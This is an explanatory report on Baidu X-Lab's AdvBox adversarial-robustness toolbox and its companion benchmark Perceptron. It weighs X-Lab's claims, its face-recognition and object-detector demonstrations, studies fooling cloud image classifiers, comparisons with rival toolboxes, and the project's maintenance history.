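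Larger networks and more training data have since improved the results. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with the same limit of 8 levels per pixel. They predicted that further scaling would level off near 90%. Human accuracy levels off at about the same point because some of the perturbed pictures no longer look like the objects they are labelled as, so at this limit ε is no longer a good proxy for whether a picture looks the same to a person.

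Adversarial training works in that it makes a model much harder to fool within the limit the user trained for. But at 74% accuracy, a model still mislabels about a quarter of the test pictures, on a small and heavily studied dataset. AdvBox's own version might do better or worse than these research models, and X-Lab gives no figure to show which.

### Perceptron, the separate robustness benchmark

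X-Lab put its robustness tests into a separate project, Perceptron. According to Ecosyste.ms, the project's repository was created in May 2019 and last changed in August 2022. The user picks a model, a picture, a test and a definition of failure. To test noise, blur and similar changes, Perceptron gradually increases the change until the model fails, and the size of the change at that point is the measure of robustness. By default it tries 10,000 levels of noise or blur and 1,000 levels of brightness or rotation, according to Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *Safety Metrics*.

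The documentation and the white paper don't list quite the same tests.

| Test | White paper | Documentation | Verifiable bound available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | Yes | Yes, for L2 and L∞ | No |
| Gaussian and uniform noise | Yes | Yes | No |
| Salt-and-pepper noise (stray white and black pixels) | Yes, as "pepper noise" | Yes | No |
| Gaussian blur | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brightness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
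| Rotation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bad weather | Yes | No | No |
| Contrast and motion blur | No | Yes | No |
| Shifts combined with rotation | No | Yes | Yes |

Unlike the other tests, the weather test is missing from Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *Summary* of supported tests, which lists no fog, rain or snow. The white paper does cite a study of how bad weather affects what a camera sees, so X-Lab may have planned the test and never released it, or left it out of the documentation.

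Perceptron Robustness Benchmark puts Carlini-Wagner on its own page, *Security Metrics*, separate from the "safety" tests. Safety here covers accidental changes, such as a dirty lens or a tilted camera, while security covers an opponent who searches for the model's weak point. The division is sensible because a good result on one doesn't imply a good result on the other. For instance, adversarial training within a small L∞ limit ε doesn't guarantee robustness to rotation, which can change many pixels by far more than ε.

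A verifiable bound is stronger evidence than a series of trials. A model that passes at 1,000 separate angles could still fail at an angle between two of them. A bound covers every angle in a range, so the label cannot change anywhere within that range. The bound holds only for the picture tested and for that one kind of change.

Perceptron is in some ways more flexible than AdvBox. AdvBox counts any misclassification as a success, while Perceptron can also require that the original label drop out of the model's top few predictions, or that an object detector miss a chosen object. It has wrappers for three object detectors and for image services from Baidu and Google. The project's front page, Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, describes support for PaddlePaddle, Baidu's own framework, as "in progress", and the list of supported models has no PaddlePaddle entry. The same page presents Perceptron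 as an improvement on AdvBox and three other toolboxes, but its comparison table omits AdvBox.

Few results are published. Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *Leaderboard* has one comparison for salt-and-pepper noise and another for verified rotation angles, followed by "Coming Soon". There is no Carlini-Wagner comparison, which would have been the most informative about resistance to an attacker.

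### AdvDetect and the claim to offer detection

The white paper's comparison of toolboxes gives AdvBox a tick for adversarial detection, and according to its introduction, the paper covers "attack, defense and detection methods". But it names no method for detecting adversarial examples and goes straight from the six defences to Perceptron. The only detector it describes is for deepfakes (forged faces), which are a different problem.

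Baidu's README describes the remaining tool, AdvDetect, in one sentence, as a toolbox "to detect adversarial examples from massive data". That would be hard even for a good detector. Suppose a detector catches 99% of adversarial examples and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary pictures. In a million pictures with 100 adversarial examples among them, it would find 99 and raise 9,999 false alarms. The false-alarm rate is therefore the first figure needed to judge AdvDetect, but Baidu's description includes no figures.

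The reviewer on Edwin Wenink's website found AdvDetect's homepage empty and could not tell whether the component differed from ODD, which attacks object detectors. The empty page gave outsiders no instructions for using a detector, though X-Lab may have written one and left it undocumented or kept it inside the company.

It is unknown whether the page ever had any content. The review has no date, so X-Lab could have filled the page afterwards, but only until 15 February 2023, when the AdvBox repository was last changed, according to Ecosyste.ms. A later record from the same index shows no newer activity. The tick in the white paper is X-Lab's own claim, unsupported by evidence of a working detector.

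## What was AdvBox used for, and what became of it?

X-Lab promoted AdvBox with three demonstrations: an attack on a face-recognition network, a T-shirt meant to hide its wearer from a smart camera, and a deepfake detector. It published no success rate for any of them. X-Lab thanked one outside research group for using the toolbox. The code has not changed since February 2023.

### The attack on FaceNet

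A face-recognition system has to handle people who were not in its training data, so it can't just pick from a fixed list of labels as an image classifier does. FaceNet, the network X-Lab attacked, instead turns each picture of a face into a list of numbers called an embedding. Two pictures of the same person should have embeddings close together, so a system can identify someone by finding the closest embedding on file.

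This was a white-box attack. According to the white paper, the researchers used gradient-based methods and rewrote the loss in terms of the distance between embeddings. With f for the network, O for the original photograph and T for a photograph of the person to impersonate, an attack of this kind looks for a small perturbation δ that minimises

‖f(O + δ) − f(T)‖₂

The evidence is three photographs. The system correctly identified Bill Gates in the first and Michael Jordan in the second, but misidentified the third as Jordan. X-Lab therefore got the attack to work at least once, but didn't publish the size of the perturbation, the number of faces it tried or the share that succeeded. The attack also alters a picture file, whereas someone trying to get past a face-recognition gate would need a perturbation that still worked in front of a camera, and would rarely have the gate's parameters.

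### The Stealth T-shirt and ODD

X-Lab showed the T-shirt at DEF CON China in 2019. The smart camera ran an open-source object detector, which drew a green box around each person it found. A pattern printed on the shirt was supposed to make the detector miss the wearer. The pattern is easy to see, so it isn't a small perturbation as the white paper defines the term.

The screenshots in the white paper show a sheet of paper standing in for part of the shirt. When the sheet covered a man in grey, the detector boxed only the man in red beside him. When the man in red was covered instead, it boxed only the man in grey, which rules out the possibility that one of them was simply hard to detect. X-Lab doesn't report a test with a blank sheet of the same size. Covering part of a body can make a detector miss it whatever is on the paper, so the screenshots don't show how much of the effect came from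 the pattern.

X-Lab also said its pattern was smaller than those in two 2019 studies and worked better when folded, distorted or turned. It supported this with more pictures. Testing the claim would require showing all three patterns to the same detector and counting the video frames in which it missed the wearer.

X-Lab may have designed the pattern with ODD, its component for attacking object detectors, but the white paper's account of the demonstration doesn't mention ODD.

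### The deepfake service

Fake Face Detect is harder to assess than the other two demonstrations because the detector runs on Baidu's servers. The white paper gives no accuracy figure and refers readers to two 2019 conference talks for details. VentureBeat reported that the service existed but didn't test it. An outsider could measure its accuracy by sending it real and forged faces, but Baidu could change the model or close the service at any time, so the result might not last.

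### The studies of commercial services

X-Lab's claim that AdvBox could attack commercial image-recognition services has more research behind it. The team published measurements on such services, though there is little sign that it used AdvBox to make them.

In *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, Goodman and Wei (2019) sent 100 cat pictures to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. They altered the pictures by adding noise, rotating them or removing colour, and in a separate test blended each cat with a background picture. The escape rate is the share of pictures for which a service's top label was no longer "cat".

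| Service | Correct before any change | Escape rate, simple changes | Escape rate, blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99 of 100 | 54% | 98% |
| Google | 97 of 100 | 98% | 98% |
| Microsoft | 58 of 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Clarifai | 97 of 100 | 98% | 98% |

Microsoft's 100% escape rate looks worse than it is, because it appears to include 42 cats that the service had mislabelled before anyone altered them. The figures for blending also come from its strongest settings, at which the original cat made up only a tenth to a fifth of the picture. Goodman and Wei point out that a person can still recognise the cat, but nobody would mistake the result for an ordinary photograph.

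Amazon's lower rate for simple changes suggests that preparing pictures before classification can help, and Goodman and Wei guessed that Amazon did this. They couldn't retrain the services, so they tested defences on their own network, which classified four kinds of animal. Training on altered pictures and filtering out noise raised its accuracy from 50% to 95% on pictures with stray black and white pixels, but only from 25% to 40% on blended pictures.

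In *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*, Goodman (2020) attacked the same four services with much fainter changes to the images. His method relied on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool another. He trained a substitute network to imitate a service's answers, ran a variant of PGD against the substitute, and sent the resulting images to the real service. The variant is designed to change the high-level features the network extracts, such as eyes and noses, as well as the label.

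Goodman gives the success rate as "over 90%" in the abstract and "almost 90%" in the conclusion. The attack needed two queries per picture, while an earlier method that learned only from a classifier's answers needed 104,342 on average. Hao's slides for a Black Hat Asia talk, *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud* (2020), report that a rival transfer method's success rate stayed below 50% on Amazon, Google and Clarifai.

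The test's design probably inflated the new method's results. Hao explains that the team trained the substitute model on the same pictures it then attacked. The test also used only one kind of animal and accepted any wrong label. An attacker who wanted a particular wrong label, or had a more varied set of pictures, would probably do worse.

Goodman and Wei made the simple changes with the general image-processing libraries scikit-image and OpenCV, and they don't mention AdvBox. In his own study, Goodman mentions it only as a convenient source of adversarial examples for training a more robust model. His PGD variant isn't in the white paper's list of attacks or in the earlier list on Baidu's front page. The studies are therefore good evidence that X-Lab's researchers could fool commercial services in 2019 and 2020, but weak evidence that an AdvBox user could.

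A later paper, *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud* (Goodman, Hao and colleagues, 2020), gave AdvBox a clearer role as part of a security routine for companies that develop machine-learning services. Developers would use AdvBox to generate examples for adversarial training, and testers would check the finished model with Perceptron.

The researchers also ran the testing step on Inception v3, an image classifier, using 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Accuracy fell from 77% on the originals to 51% with simulated rain, 40% with snow, 30% after rotation and 20% with blur. The rain and snow results show that the weather test missing from Perceptron's documentation existed in some form by August 2020.

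These results cast doubt on the defence the team recommended, which was to blur incoming pictures and use adversarial training. Blur reduced this network's accuracy more than any other change for which the paper gives a figure. A lighter blur might do less harm, and a network can learn to handle blurred pictures, but anyone following the advice should first measure the effect on ordinary pictures. The paper covers thermometer encoding better than the white paper does. Goodman and colleagues cite the study that broke the method and leave it out of their own recommendations.

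### Who else used it

Baidu's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, lists four papers under the heading "Who use/cite AdvBox", but only one of them is a reported case of use.

That case is *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters* (Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues, 2019). The researchers, from the Chinese display maker BOE, wanted to see how image networks reach their answers. They froze a network's internal on-off states for a given picture, which left a linear system they could analyse, and then calculated which label each pixel pushed the network towards.

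As one test, they altered pictures with FGSM. When the attack succeeded, the pixels' votes moved away from the correct label, but most didn't go to the new one and seemed to scatter across the 1,000 possible labels. In the white paper, X-Lab thanks the group for using AdvBox. If the group made the FGSM examples with AdvBox, the toolbox did what Baidu had built it to do and saved the researchers from coding a known attack themselves.

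The other entries add little. X-Lab thanks the DEEPSEC team, which built a rival platform for testing attacks and defences, only for citing AdvBox. Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2021), in *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension*, list it among nine tools and papers on robustness. To test systems that answer questions about a text, they swapped characters for lookalikes, replaced words and paraphrased sentences, none of which AdvBox's image attacks can do. The fourth paper, by Ting Deng and Zhigang Zeng, is about making adversarial examples by distorting the meaningful part of a picture. AdvBox does work on images, but it isn't clear from the README whether they ran the code.

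Later surveys still mentioned AdvBox. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan et al., 2023) lists it among 12 existing libraries and describes these as containing mostly white-box or early black-box attacks. That fits AdvBox, whose two black-box attacks date from 2016. BlackboxBench has 59 black-box attacks, published between 2017 and 2023.

Research papers probably understate how many people tried AdvBox, because engineers who test their own company's models rarely publish the results. By the latest count from Ecosyste.ms, 1,393 GitHub users had starred (bookmarked) the repository, which had 265 forks (personal copies), and 33 people had opened 37 issues to report problems or ask questions. These figures show a fair amount of interest but don't measure how many people used AdvBox for real work.

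### The comparison with other toolboxes

X-Lab's white paper compares AdvBox with four alternatives: CleverHans, Foolbox, IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and DEEPSEC. Its table lists adversarial defences as a feature of all five tools, but two independent comparisons contradict this.

*Machine Learning in Python* (Raschka, Patterson and Nolet, 2020) reviewed the same five toolboxes within months of the white paper. It found no defences in CleverHans or Foolbox, but noted that the CleverHans developers planned to add some. *AdvSecureNet* (Catal and Günther, 2024) counted one defence in CleverHans and none in Foolbox.

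| Toolbox | X-Lab, 2020 | Raschka and colleagues, 2020 | Catal and Günther, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | Yes | None | 1 |
| Foolbox | Yes | None | None |
| ART | Yes | 9 | 37 |
| DEEPSEC | Yes | 10 | Not included |
| AdvBox | Yes | 6 | Not included |

The tick for Foolbox is therefore probably wrong. Whether the one for CleverHans is right depends on the version and on what counts as a defence. The Foolbox mistake is odd because X-Lab had built on that toolbox and could have presented defences as an advantage over it.

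ART was the stronger rival. In the table from Raschka and colleagues, it has all six of AdvBox's defences and at least three more, and more than 15 attacks compared with AdvBox's six. It also works with PyTorch, TensorFlow and MXNet. AdvBox's one clear advantage in that table is its support for PaddlePaddle, Baidu's framework, which no other toolbox supported. This gave PaddlePaddle users a good reason to choose AdvBox.

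The review has flaws too. Its text and table list different supported frameworks for CleverHans and DEEPSEC. Its AdvBox column lists exactly the six attacks and six defences in the white paper, and marks local search "no", although AdvBox's command-line tool runs that attack. Raschka and colleagues may well have taken the column from the white paper without checking the code, so their count of AdvBox's features is weak support for X-Lab's count.

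X-Lab also gave AdvBox a tick for "actual attack scenario", meaning the demonstrations. The tick is fair in that the repository contained code for them, but the demonstrations have no measured results to compare with anyone else's.

### Maintenance after 2020

Development of AdvBox stopped soon after its competitors had overtaken it in size. The last push, or upload of changes, was on 15 February 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms. The last work by a person may have been earlier, because automated tools can push changes too. Of the repository's 63 pull requests (proposed changes), 36 came from Dependabot, a GitHub service that suggests updates for outdated libraries. The owners haven't archived the repository, so it isn't formally closed.

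The project had always depended on one account, and no larger group could take over. In mid-2024, ART had 105 contributors and Foolbox had 32. Ecosyste.ms lists 19 for AdvBox in one record and 21 in another, and most of them made only one or two commits. X-Lab never published a formal release on GitHub, which makes AdvBox results harder to reproduce.

Installing the code is now awkward. AdvBox supports Python 3, according to Baidu's README, but the requirements file still pins TensorFlow 1.10.1, which has no build for any Python newer than 3.6. The file also lists packages such as futures and subprocess32, which add Python 3 features to Python 2, so the list seems to come from a Python 2 installation.

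The promise may still be true of parts of the code. A separate setup file lists only five general packages, with no fixed versions, and leaves the choice of framework to the user. Someone who installs AdvBox that way avoids the old pinned versions but has to test which newer ones work. Neither file lists PaddlePaddle, PyTorch or MXNet.

A reviewer on Edwin Wenink's website called AdvBox's documentation "incomplete and not very user-friendly" but praised its wide range of tutorials. The reviewer considered Foolbox more comprehensive and properly documented. The tutorials are probably the most useful part for a newcomer, if the old framework versions they were written for still run.

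### PaddleSleeve and the alternatives

PaddlePaddle's security page recommends PaddleSleeve, a set of tools from the framework's own developers for testing and improving the security and privacy of models. PaddleSleeve overlaps with AdvBox and Perceptron in its tools for adversarial training and for testing models with adversarial examples and imitations of natural changes. Its privacy tools include a test of whether an attacker can work out which records a model learned from.

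PaddleSleeve has therefore taken over AdvBox's role for PaddlePaddle users, at least in the official advice. It is unclear whether PaddleSleeve reused any of AdvBox's code. The security page doesn't mention AdvBox, and two toolboxes can offer the same well-known methods without sharing code. The recommendation also doesn't prove that anyone was still maintaining PaddleSleeve in 2025 or 2026.

For other frameworks, the best evidence on maintenance is Catal and Günther's comparison of 26 June 2024, which lists ART as actively maintained but not Foolbox or CleverHans, although Foolbox had received changes that year. Catal and Günther were introducing their own toolbox and had a reason to stress the neglect of others, so their favourable verdict on ART is more convincing. The comparison is too old to show whether ART or Foolbox remained active in 2025 and 2026.
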